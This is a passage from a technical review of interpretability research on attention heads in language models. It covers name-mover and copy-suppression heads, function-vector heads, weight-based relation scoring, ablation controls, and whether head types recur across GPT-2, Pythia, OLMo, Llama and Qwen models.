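|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| Current token | 14 | 11 | 9 |
| Induction | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| First token | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| No class | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Heads that attend to the current token are common in both surveys but have received little study. Yamagiwa and colleagues call them identity heads and found that one in GPT-2 Small, L4H7, has weights that overlap strongly with those of many earlier and later heads. L4H7 could therefore act as a relay between them, but the residual stream already carries information from layer to layer at the same position, so it is unclear what a relay would add.

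From these rankings, Xu concludes that 17 to 19 per cent of heads do identifiable specialised work at every model size from 124 to 410 million parameters. The method largely determines this figure, because Xu classified only the top 30 of 144 heads in the two smaller models and the top 80 of 384 in Pythia 410M, which capped the result at 20.8 per cent in each model. A second method gave about 18 per cent for both Pythia models but between 4.7 and 27.3 per cent for three larger models. There is little reason to expect a constant fraction in other models.

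### Why counts and labels change

The number of heads counted as a given type depends heavily on the threshold. In Pythia 1B, three heads have an induction selectivity of at least 50, six have at least 30 and eleven have at least 10. In OLMoE, the same four heads qualify at 30 and at 50. The count of induction heads is therefore fairly stable in OLMoE but partly arbitrary in Pythia 1B. In a text of 256 tokens, a head can reach a selectivity of 50 with only about 16 per cent of its attention on the target.

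Many heads attend to a sink by default, so a survey that labels each head only by its main target will miss any other class they belong to. In Pythia 410M, L11H14 has a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for the induction target. Its main target makes it a sink head, yet removing it alone halves the model's accuracy on "A B … A". Xu checked all 384 heads for induction, whatever their main label, and found 11 with a selectivity of at least 50. Only three of these were among the 30 heads in the table above.

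A head's label can also depend on where in the text researchers measure its attention. Xu classified heads in the GPT-2-style model at the last token of each text, then repeated the test at four other positions. Only seven of the nine previous-token heads and 11 of the 14 current-token heads kept their labels at all five positions.

Even the much-studied labels for GPT-2 Small's heads have changed. When Yamagiwa and colleagues rescored the heads, L0H5 had the highest duplicate-token score, so they gave it the duplicate-token label that L0H10 had held. They also extended the previous-token and induction labels to unlabeled heads that ranked in the top ten for either score. L10H7 has a high induction score but kept its old label, which describes how it lowers the scores of names. Later studies that use these labels as ground truth will get somewhat different results depending on the version.

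All of these surveys begin with a list of patterns, so they can miss heads that do something else. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) uses no such list. It estimates what each head usually writes for a given token across a large body of text, then ranks heads by how far their output departs from that in a particular context. Heads already known for in-context learning cluster near the top, alongside heads that track position or content. Researchers can use the ranking to choose heads to examine, but they still need tests like the ones above to find out what each head does.

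## Recurring heads identified by what they write

Two heads can attend to the same token and have opposite effects. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", several late heads in GPT-2 Small attend to "Mary", but some raise the logit of "Mary" and others lower it. Classifying these heads by attention pattern would group them together, so researchers tell them apart by what they write.

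### The heads that choose between two names

*Interpretability in the Wild* calls this task indirect object identification. Each test sentence names two people, repeats one of them (the subject) and stops where the other name should come. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the subject's name 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

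The researchers traced the circuit backwards from the logits by path patching, taking the replacement outputs from sentences that contained three unrelated names. They found 26 heads in seven classes. The main steps are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads attend to the token after the first "John" and supply similar information.
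2. At the last token, four S-inhibition heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10) attend to the second "John" and bring that information forward. The S stands for "subject".
3. Three name movers (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) use the information in their queries, which makes them attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". They raise the logit of the name they attend to.
4. Two negative name movers (L10H7 and L11H10) also attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit.

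The other two classes are the previous-token heads, which the induction heads need, and the eight backup name movers.

To check that name movers copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP and multiplied it by each head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding. For all three name movers, that name was among the five highest logits more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the OV matrix, the name was in the top five 98 per cent of the time for the negative name movers and 12 per cent for an average head.

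This test doesn't work for S-inhibition heads, because they mainly affect the queries of later heads. The researchers instead changed either the repeated name or its position and measured how the name movers responded. Both changes had an effect, but changing the position had a larger one. When they altered only the position information coming from the duplicate-token and induction heads, the logit difference fell by at least 88 per cent of the amount it fell when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name while keeping its position produced less than 8 per cent of that fall. The S-inhibition heads therefore mostly pass on the position of "John", which a table of output tokens would not reveal. The induction heads also play an unusual role here, because they help to locate a name instead of promoting the token that followed it.

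Knowing the circuit helped the researchers find sentences on which the model fails. If GPT-2 Small detects the wrong answer by its repetition, repeating the right answer should cause errors. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. With a control sentence about John instead, the share was 0.4 per cent.

With everything else mean-ablated, the 26 heads keep 87 per cent of the logit difference. However, the researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found some that left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart. The full model must therefore have ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

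### Copy suppression

It is odd for a trained model to contain heads that lower the right answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained this by studying L10H7 on ordinary text. They found that its main job is to correct other components that copy too readily. In "All's fair in love and", it works as follows:

1. Components in earlier layers predict that "love" will come next, a word already in the text.
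2. L10H7's query at "and" reflects this prediction and matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
3. The head's OV matrix lowers the logit of "love". This leaves more probability for other words, including "war".

In the sentence about Mary and John, the token that earlier heads copy is correct. L10H7 still lowers its logit, but not by enough to change the model's answer.

#### Evidence from the weights

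McDougall and colleagues used the effective OV circuit to check the third step. For 84.7 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten whose logits L10H7 lowered most. On real text, when L10H7 attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten in 78.2 per cent of cases.

For the second step, they built a similar table from the QK matrix:

$$W_U \, W_{QK} \, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E).$$

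Each row uses one token's unembedding vector as the query, representing a prediction of that token, and compares it with every token's MLP0 representation as the key. In 95.7 per cent of rows, the best match was the predicted token itself. The identical token ranked much lower when the researchers used MLP0 representations for both query and key, which indicates that L10H7 responds more to what the model is about to predict than to the token it has just read. The second test was needed because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the first result might have come from matching identical tokens, as a duplicate-token head does.

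#### How much of the head this explains

To measure how much of L10H7's behaviour is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else it does. They kept its output only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from that output they kept only the part that lowered the attended token's own logit. They then compared the result with mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect:

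$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head removed}}}.$$

Here $\overline{D}$ is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the altered predictions are from the model's normal ones. For example, if removing the head gives a divergence of 0.100 and keeping only copy suppression gives 0.023, copy suppression explains 77 per cent of the head's effect. The measured value was 76.9 per cent overall and 88.1 per cent in the 1 per cent of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most.

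The calculation keeps L10H7's real attention weights on the surviving tokens, so 76.9 per cent includes whatever determines how strongly it attends to each of them. McDougall and colleagues say they cannot predict precisely when the head will suppress a token or by how much. Even so, "copy suppression" describes much more of L10H7 than "succession" does of L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B, where it accounted for 38.2 per cent of the reduced loss. (The two studies use different measures, but the gap is wide.)

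Copy suppression also explains why L10H7 has a high induction score. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, L10H7 attends to the earlier copy of the token that induction heads predict and lowers that token's logit. A label based on its attention pattern would therefore be "induction head", though its effect is nearly the opposite. Of all the heads in GPT-2 Small, it ranked highest both for suppressing names and for suppressing the continuation of repeated sequences.

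#### Its part in self-repair

If the name movers stop predicting "Mary", L10H7 and L11H10 have less to suppress, so part of the lost logit difference comes back. This is the released opposition that Ahmad and colleagues describe. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the self-repair by later heads to these two heads. The same circuit also contains real backup heads, which attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, then attend to it more and raise its logit when the name movers stop. Both accounts of self-repair can therefore be right, but about different heads.

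#### Negative heads in other models

McDougall and colleagues ran the QK test on every head in GPT-2 Medium. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that most strongly lowered the model's prediction of the correct name. The researchers also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, but did not work out the mechanism in either GPT-2 Medium or Pythia.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, describe related heads in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They showed each model a dozen sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant ones and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and asked it to label a new sentence. A group of heads they call brakes lowers the logit of the most recent label, which corrects a bias towards it.

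In Qwen3-4B, removing 24 brakes raised the correct label's log-probability relative to the other label's by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for a matched-random control. In Llama-3.2-3B, the same comparison gave 1.90 and 0.12. No single head in the layers searched in Llama changed the result by more than 0.12, so a search for one strong head like L10H7 would have missed this group. The brakes may not use the same mechanism as L10H7, since they suppress the most recent label rather than any word the model is about to copy.

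### Heads that carry the task

A prompt such as "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" shows the model a task without naming it. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a small set of attention heads carries information about the task to the end of the prompt. The researchers found these heads, in GPT-J and larger models, by the following procedure:

1. For a task $t$, run the model on many prompts that demonstrate it. Average each head's output at the last token to get $\bar a_h^{\,t}$.
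2. Run the model on prompts whose examples give no information about the task. Replace one head's output with $\bar a_h^{\,t}$ and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Average this rise over many prompts. The heads with the largest averages are the function-vector heads, $\mathcal{A}$.
4. Add up their average outputs to get the function vector for the task:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_h^{\,t}.$$

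Adding $v_t$ to the residual stream of an unrelated prompt can make the model carry out the task. For instance, adding the vector for opposites should make "slow" more likely after "fast", even if the prompt gives no examples. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) applies the same method to relations between objects in images.

The output of a function-vector head depends on the task as well as the attended token, unlike that of a successor head or a name mover. A head meets the definition if its output helps the model when the examples are uninformative, whichever tokens it promotes.

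#### Comparison with induction heads

Both function-vector and induction heads could explain how a model learns from examples in its prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares the two sets and finds that they have few heads in common. Most induction heads are in early-middle layers, and function-vector heads are slightly deeper. After ablating each type and measuring in-context learning, the researchers concluded that function-vector heads drive it.

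This may still be compatible with the proposal by Olsson and colleagues that induction heads produce most in-context learning, because they measured how much better a model predicts later tokens of a text than earlier ones. Predictions also improve when a text merely repeats names and phrases, and induction heads could cause much of this improvement even if they contribute little to tasks shown by example.

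Function-vector heads also have relatively high induction scores, and vice versa. Ablating one type may therefore remove some of the other mechanism.

The selection method also affects which heads count as function-vector heads. Adler and colleagues chose heads by how much their outputs on a task differ from their usual outputs, without patching. In their results for language, this method and the procedure above shared only two of ten heads, but the vectors from both selections reached the same best score, 0.40. Several sets of heads may carry enough information about a task to make the model perform it, which would make it hard to tell which set the model normally relies on.

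### Scoring every head for twenty relations

The successor score tests a head's weights for a single relation between tokens. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) use a method called MAPS to test for 20 relations, including country to capital, adjective to comparative ("big" to "bigger"), word to first letter, English to Spanish, and year to following year.

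For a relation $R$, let $D_R$ be a set of token pairs $(s,t)$, such as ("France", "Paris"), and let $m_s$ be the logits that the head's weights give for input $s$. The score is

$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\big[\,t \in \operatorname{top}_k(m_s)\,\big],$$

which is the share of pairs for which the right answer is among the head's $k$ highest logits. To find heads that suppress the answer, Elhelo and Geva use $-m_s$ instead. For most relations $k$ is 10, but for copying it is 1. In the Llama-3.1 models these values rise to 25 and 3, because a larger vocabulary contains more variants of each word. A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15 per cent.

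That threshold is low, so Elhelo and Geva applied the test to random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real weights. In five of the six models, no random matrix passed. In the sixth, GPT-2 XL, five passed, compared with 250 of its 1,200 real heads.

MAPS is stricter than the successor score in that the right answer has to compete with the whole vocabulary, not just with its own sequence, but more lenient in that the answer doesn't have to come first. If a head attends to "1728" and promotes "1727", "1728" and "1729" together, MAPS would count "1729" as a correct answer, whereas the successor score would count the head as a copying head. This leniency may be why 22 heads in Pythia-12B and 47 in GPT-2 XL qualify for "year to following year", even though heads with high successor scores are rare. In GPT-2 Medium, many of the heads known for copying names also qualify.

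#### Removing the heads for the following year

Elhelo and Geva then tested whether models depend on the heads that MAPS selects. They gave each model prompts such as "1300-> 1301; 1000-> 1001; 1728->" and set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position. The table shows the share of correct answers. The last column gives the average for other tasks with these year heads removed, with the intact model's average in brackets.

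| Model | Heads removed | Intact | Without year heads | Without random heads | Other tasks without year heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 56 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.79 (0.83) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 52 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.71 (0.73) |
| GPT-2 XL | 54 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.45 (0.71) |

The heads chosen from the weights are necessary for this succession task. In the two Pythia models, removing them lowered performance on other tasks only slightly, so the removal did not just damage the model in general. The evidence from GPT-2 XL is weaker because performance on the only other task also dropped.

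At least 34 of the 56 heads in Pythia-12B scored below the 15 per cent threshold, and some of the others may only help to copy the year, so the result does not mean that all 56 add one to a year. The random heads also came from anywhere in the model, while those that MAPS identifies are mostly in the middle and upper layers, so the two groups were not matched by layer. Removing the heads one at a time, starting with the highest successor score, would show how many of them are necessary for the task.

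Removing heads had less consistent effects for other relations. In Pythia-12B, removing them reduced accuracy by at least 32 per cent for each of the ten relations tested, compared with at most 13 per cent for random heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 154 heads selected for turning nouns into pronouns left accuracy at 0.98.

#### Relations shared across models

Elhelo and Geva note that a relation's highest-scoring head tends to score similarly in different models, and they take this as support for universality. In their results for individual models, the similarity varies a good deal by relation. The table gives the highest score of any head.

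| Relation | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-6.9B | Pythia-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to following year | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Copying a name | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Country to capital | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Word to first letter | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
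| Word to homophone | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The following-year relation is one of the most consistent across models, but only three models were tested on it, and two of those are from the same family. The Llama models have no score because their tokenizer leaves too few usable pairs of years. All five models have heads for copying names and naming capitals, and almost none has a head for homophones. These results fit weak universality, since many of the same kinds of head appear in each model but at different strengths. Direct comparison with the Llama models is less exact because the values of $k$ differ.

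The Llama-3.1 models also differ in using grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. Elhelo and Geva found that heads in the same group often implement the same relation, or that one head suppresses what another promotes. This is expected, because the heads share $W_V$, one of the two matrices multiplied to form the OV matrix. Four copying heads in one group are therefore weaker evidence that copying heads are common than four in separate groups, so head counts in Llama-3.1 and Pythia are not fully comparable.

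### Where weights and activations disagree

Elhelo and Geva compared the weight scores with what heads write in a running model. They used prompts such as "This is a document about England", recorded each head's output at "England", and checked whether that output gave "London" one of the highest logits. They did this both with the head's attention restricted to "England" and with normal attention.

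With restricted attention, most relations in Llama-3.1-8B had correlations between 0.71 and 0.95 across heads. With normal attention, many of these correlations stayed about as high, but the one for "word to last letter" fell from 0.67 to 0.36. For "year to following year", correlations in the two Pythia models and GPT-2 XL were between 0.90 and 0.94 with restricted attention and between 0.74 and 0.79 with normal attention.

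Attention head L8H11 in GPT-2 Small has a name-copying score of 0.88, calculated from its weights. It copied only 23 per cent of names when the prompt was "This is a document about" followed by a name, but 92 per cent when the prompt was "John->John; Donna-> Donna;" followed by a new name and an arrow. Depending on which of these prompts a researcher tried, they might call L8H11 a name-copying head or dismiss it.

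L8H11 is one of 21 name-copying heads that MAPS found in GPT-2 Small besides the three name movers. Elhelo and Geva took the heads among these 21 that were not already known from the indirect-object circuit and made them attend to the name. Their weight scores and activation scores then had a correlation of 0.94. The two scores therefore differ for these heads mainly because the heads do not always attend to the name, rather than because the weights are a poor guide to what they would write.

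Examining a model's weights sometimes reveals heads that examining its activations misses. Six of the 21 heads are backup name movers, which *Interpretability in the Wild* identified only after knocking out the main name movers. MAPS picked out these six without running the model. But MAPS can't detect a head that outputs something other than a recognisable token, such as the position information that S-inhibition heads pass on. Such outputs may be especially common in early layers, where MAPS identifies few heads.

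### How many jobs a head has

MAPS also counts how many of the four categories (algorithmic, factual, linguistic and translation) each head covers. Among heads with at least one relation, 38 per cent covered more than one category in GPT-2 XL, 29 per cent in Phi-2, 20 per cent in both Pythia models and 11 per cent in both Llama-3.1 models. Elhelo and Geva suggest that each head handles more relations in smaller models, and that grouped-query attention may explain the low figure in Llama-3.1-8B. The percentages cover only the 20 relations tested, so they exclude other tasks such as completing acronyms.

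To look for other functions, they found the 30 tokens on which each head's OV matrix had the largest effect relative to the length of the token's vector. For each token, they listed the five output tokens with the highest logits, then asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62 per cent of the 2,224 heads in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL. Human judges checked a sample and, in 80 per cent of cases, agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. One of the heads, L16H11 in Pythia-6.9B, turns "week" into "month", "month" into "year" and "years" into "decade". It moves up a list of time units much as a successor head moves along the days of the week, though no successor score had included that list.

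*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a survey of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small that starts from features instead of token pairs. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of all the heads in a layer, laid end to end. Each direction $d_k$ it learns therefore splits into one block per head, $d_k^{\,1}, d_k^{\,2}, \dots$, and the relative size of a block,

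$$\frac{\lVert d_k^{\,h} \rVert}{\sum_{h'} \lVert d_k^{\,h'} \rVert},$$

estimates how much of feature $k$ comes from head $h$. For each head, the researchers took the ten features with the largest shares, looked at the texts that activated them and tried to group them by meaning. The results agreed with earlier findings about well-studied heads.

The method is better at showing that a head has several jobs than that it has only one. A head is probably polysemantic if its ten features are about unrelated things, but even if they all seem to concern the same thing, it may have other jobs whose features rank lower. For example, a survey of L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B might find ten features about numbers and dates and miss the acronyms. The researchers warn of this, and add that the method does not detect jobs that several heads perform together.

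## Testing whether the same head type recurs across models

Researchers can test whether a head type recurs across models by comparing the heads' attention patterns, what the heads write, or how much removing them reduces performance. Heads that match on one of these measures may not match on the others.

### Five claims about recurrence

The table lists five claims in order of how much they demand, with the evidence that each one needs.

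| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Pattern: both models have a head that attends in the same way | The same attention score, measured on the same texts |
| Depth: the heads sit at a similar depth | The share of the model's layers below each head, in enough models to rule out chance |
| Output: the heads write the same thing | A test of the OV matrix, such as the successor score, or a comparison of recorded outputs |
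| Damage: removing the heads harms the same task | The same prompts and ablation in both models, with a control for removing other heads |
| Partners: the heads work with the same other components | Patching experiments that trace what each head reads and what uses its output |

The claims are only loosely ordered, because researchers can have evidence for a later one without evidence for an earlier one. For example, they may know that removing a certain head breaks a model but not know what the head outputs. Weak universality requires matching outputs and some evidence that the head matters, and strong universality also requires matching partners.

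A head's number within its layer is irrelevant to all five. A transformer adds up the outputs of a layer's heads, so their order makes no difference, and there is no reason to expect similar heads to have the same number in separately trained models.

For successor heads, the claim about output has the best support, because Gould and colleagues applied the same weight test to models from several developers. The heads also appear at fairly similar depths, with between half and three quarters of each model's layers below them. Counting from 0, researchers found them in layer 9 of 12 in GPT-2 Small, layer 12 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B, layers 10, 11 and 13 of 18 in Anthropic's model, and layer 20 of 32 in Llama-2-7B.

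The damage caused by removing these heads supports the claim that the same type recurs across models, but the results are hard to compare because each team used its own prompts, ablations and measures. Elhelo and Geva used one procedure on three models, but they removed more than 50 heads at a time. The main evidence on whether a head type works with the same partner components across models is the partial resemblance that Lan and colleagues found between GPT-2 Small and Llama-2-7B.

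#### How much two runs of the same recipe differ

A difference between two model families means little if two runs of the same training setup differ just as much. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu trained a model with 51 million parameters six times, changing only the random seed. The training text was short stories, some with an inserted codeword that the model had to repeat later. All six models learned to do this, but the heads Xu's method identified were all in layer 0 in one model and in layers 5 to 7, the last three layers, in the other five.

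The same function can therefore appear at opposite ends of a model, at least in models this small. Finding heads at similar depths supports the claim that two models share a head type, but a difference in depth does not rule it out.

### Matched-random controls

Removing almost any part of a model can do some harm. To estimate how much, researchers use a matched-random control. They remove the same number of heads from each of the same layers, chosen at random from the heads they did not originally pick.

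In the model that used layer 0, removing the four chosen heads reduced codeword accuracy from 84 to 15 per cent, while removing four other heads from the layer left it at 85 per cent. Xu also removed all 16 heads in the layer to get an upper limit on the damage. Accuracy fell to 13 per cent, and the loss on ordinary text rose from 1.71 to 3.96, compared with 1.82 when only the four chosen heads were removed. The four heads therefore accounted for most of the layer's effect on codeword accuracy but little of its effect on ordinary text.

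Control heads have to come from the same layers as the heads being tested. Xu also removed heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 of layer 0, the four that mattered in the first model, from a second model trained with another seed. Accuracy fell from 53 to 25 per cent, and Xu concluded that the two models share these heads. But head numbers are arbitrary, so matching numbers would be a coincidence, and the random heads used as controls came from layers 6 and 7. Removing random heads from layer 0 might have lowered accuracy just as much.

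Comparing against only one random set of heads can also mislead, so Xu used ten in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*. Ten is still a small number, because if the chosen heads were no different from the others, they would do more damage than all ten random sets one time in eleven.

Even when control heads come from the right layers, removing them can have too little or too much effect for a fair comparison. In each of the three models in that study, more than half the heads attend mainly to the first token and probably write little to the residual stream. A random sample of heads from a later layer will include many of these, so removing the sample may have almost no effect. Xu found no such heads in the first two layers, where removing a few heads at random can badly damage the model. Matching heads by the size of their output, as well as by layer, would make the comparison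 fairer.

### Four tasks in three models

The ten-draw study compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 64 alternative feed-forward networks but uses only 8 of them for each token, so the model uses about 1 billion of its roughly 7 billion parameters at a time. OLMo and OLMoE were trained on similar web text, and Pythia was trained on the Pile.

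Xu tested the models on choosing between two names, naming a later year, continuing an ordered sequence, and variable binding. A variable-binding prompt might read "Mary lives in Paris. John lives in Rome. Mary lives in". Every word in the prompts was a single token in all three models, so tokenizer differences could not affect the results.

For each task, Xu selected heads by where they attend, replaced each head's output with its average, and measured the change in accuracy, which is how often the correct answer ranked first. Xu calls each selection rule a screen. The table shows the leading screen for each model and task, with the change in accuracy in percentage points.

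| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | Previous-token heads, −82 | S-inhibition heads, −32 | Name movers, −18 |
| Later year | Heads attending to the start year, −69 | Heads attending to the start year, −1 | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Next in sequence | Heads attending to the current token, −38 | Heads attending to the current token, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
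| Variable binding | Heads attending to the right city, +37 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

Xu sorts the results of such tests into five outcomes:

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary cause | The largest effect for that model and task, and at least three times the control | Name movers in OLMoE: −18, control −0.5 |
| Secondary cause | Also at least three times the control, but another screen has a larger effect | S-inhibition heads on names in Pythia: −33, control −4 |
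| Correlate | The heads attend as expected, but removing them does little or no harm | Name movers in Pythia: +7, control +3 |
| Interferer | The model does better without the heads | Heads attending to the right city in Pythia: +37, control −8 |
| Null | The effect is no clearer than that of random heads | S-inhibition heads in OLMoE: +1, control −11 |

These categories are useful, but they can overlap. Pythia's name movers count as a correlate because removing them alone slightly improved performance. Removing the S-inhibition heads alone caused a 33-point drop, but removing both groups caused a 53-point drop and made the model prefer the wrong name on average. The name movers therefore also behave like a backup, contributing when the S-inhibition heads are removed.

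The result can also depend on whether a test measures accuracy or logits. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads had no clear effect on accuracy but reduced the average gap between the logits of the right and wrong names from 3.95 to 0.95. Removing OLMo's heads for the start year also barely affected accuracy, but it lowered the logits of correct years by 1.98 relative to incorrect ones.

The only clear case of interference came from a flaw in the screen. Four of the five heads it chose in Pythia attend mainly to the first token and only secondarily to the city. Xu excluded such heads and took the top five of the rest, and removing those reduced accuracy by 16 points. The same correction failed in OLMo, where removing the original heads reduced accuracy by 27 points but removing the replacements changed it by less than one point, so the filter had discarded heads that OLMo uses for the task.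 Xu recommends removing the heads one at a time to find out which ones help.

#### What the grid shows

Xu concludes that no two of the 12 combinations share a primary screen with a similar effect. The variable binding results do not fit that conclusion well, because OLMo and OLMoE both depend most on previous-token heads, with effects of −32 and −38.

The two-name task gives stronger evidence that models differ. Removing the previous-token heads lowered Pythia's accuracy by 82 points but raised OLMo's by 6 and OLMoE's by 26. All three models have heads with this attention pattern, but removing them doesn't consistently reduce accuracy. The comparison would be more secure with the same ten-draw control, but the published results of that control cover only the task-specific screens for names, years and sequences. Xu also had only one trained copy of each model and so could not separate differences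 between model families from differences between seeds.

Xu suggested, based on results from OLMoE, that mixture-of-experts models build many abilities on previous-token heads. The evidence comes from one such model, and its result for years gives the suggestion little support. Removing eight previous-token heads lowered accuracy on years by 6.0 points and removing five heads chosen for that task lowered it by 4.6, but the five heads had a slightly larger effect on the logits. OLMo, which is not a mixture of experts, also relies most on previous-token heads for variable binding.

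#### The disputed GPT-2 result

Xu states that GPT-2 Small cannot do the task with two names, and reports that it scored the right name above the wrong one in only 57 per cent of prompts. *Interpretability in the Wild* puts that figure at 99.3 per cent. Xu probably tested a different model. In Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, "GPT-2 124M" refers to a model with the same design and size as OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, but trained separately with the nanoGPT code on FineWeb-10B, a sample of web text. The later paper, which reports the 57 per cent figure, does not name its checkpoint, so this is an inference. If it is correct, Xu's result does not conflict with the earlier work on OpenAI's model.

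### Does the succession result challenge successor heads?

For succession, Xu used 118 sequences of five items, drawn from days, months, ordinal words and the numbers 1 to 99. Xu screened for the five heads that attended most strongly from the last item to itself. The table shows the models' accuracy, the change after ablation, and the standard deviation across the ten random draws.

| Model | Intact accuracy (%) | Chosen heads removed (points) | Random heads removed (points) |
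|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78.8 | −38 | −21 ± 30 |
| OLMo 1B | 80.5 | −81 | −58 ± 18 |
| OLMoE | 76.3 | −2 | −21 ± 32 |

None of the three screens comes close to Xu's threshold of three times the control. In Pythia, removing one random set of heads caused a 73-point drop, almost twice the drop from removing the chosen heads. OLMo got nothing right without the chosen heads, but removing random heads from the same layer also eliminated most of its accuracy. In OLMoE, removing the chosen heads did less damage than removing the average random set. Xu acknowledges that controls are unreliable when the chosen heads are in layer 0, and puts more weight on the 58 points that OLMoE lost without its previous-token heads. That drop is large, but Xu reports no control figure for it.

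These results say little about whether the models have successor heads, because Xu chose the heads by attention and never calculated a successor score.

All five heads chosen in OLMo, and two of the five in OLMoE, are in layer 0. The successor score assumes that a head reads the output of the first MLP, but in these models that MLP runs after the layer 0 heads, so they cannot be successor heads in the sense that Gould and colleagues tested. In Pythia, the top choice is L3H5, which gives 91 per cent of its attention to the previous token and 7 per cent to the current one. Elsewhere, Xu uses it as the model's example of a previous-token head. Another choice, L7H0, is an induction head.

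The damage in OLMoE is also compatible with a successor head, since previous-token heads could support the task while another head increments. But Xu's results do undermine the practice of finding a head type in one model and then using its attention pattern to identify the same type in another.

A direct test would be straightforward because every item in Xu's sequences is a single token in all three models. A researcher could calculate each head's successor score on these sequences, remove the highest-scoring heads, and compare the effect with that of removing random heads from the same layers. This would also extend the evidence to models released in 2024, since the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models that Gould and colleagues scored date from 2023 or earlier. Elhelo and Geva later examined Llama-3.1, but its tokenizer left too few usable pairs of years to test succession.

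### Different circuits can do the same thing

Two circuits with different connections may carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this within individual models. Five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, had to complete patterns such as "A B C D … A B C" with D. The researchers made four sets of patterns, each using tokens from a different frequency band, from rare to common, and a fifth set that mixed the bands as ordinary text does. They then ran ACDC, an automated search that removes connections with little effect on the output, three times for each model and set, which produced 75 circuits.

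The models may process rare and common tokens in similar ways, even though the circuits for them had different connections. Connections found for only one frequency band also helped with the others, and in the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of token also gave different circuits, so each search seems to find one of several sets of connections that work about equally well.

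Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their methods could detect when two tasks rely on different components. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to give a memorised answer after another. Ablation had already shown that six of these models used different components for the two tasks, and the circuit search and transfer tests also detected the difference.

The study made each comparison within one model, so it is not evidence that heads recur across models. It does show that researchers need to know how much the circuits vary when they repeat the search on one model, and whether each circuit still works on the other's prompts, before concluding that two models connect their heads differently.

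Researchers also need to test the connections between components. A common shortcut keeps every outgoing connection from any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. This raised the measured accuracy of some circuits by as much as 85 percentage points. A list of important heads, such as those in Xu's grid, therefore does not show which components those heads work with. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Tigges and colleagues that found consistent circuits for the two-name task across Pythia models of different sizes, which is some evidence of shared connections within one model family.

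### One circuit in three model families

The circuit for learning invented labels, which includes the "brakes" described earlier, gives the most detailed evidence about partners across families. Gao and Gao tested it in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each prompt lists labelled sentences, then ends with a new one. The circuit works as follows:

1. At each label in the prompt, heads in the middle layers write the class of the sentence before it (pleasant or unpleasant).
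2. At the end of the prompt, heads in later layers, called readers, attend to labels whose stored class matches the new sentence and copy them.
3. Duplicate-token heads detect whether any label has appeared twice. If none has, the readers mostly attend to the first token and copy no label.
4. The brakes lower the logit of the most recent label.

Before comparing the models, Gao and Gao defined what would count as replication. The same intervention had to have an effect in the same direction, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, and the matched control had to stay within noise. The size of the effect could vary, and it varied by up to a factor of three.

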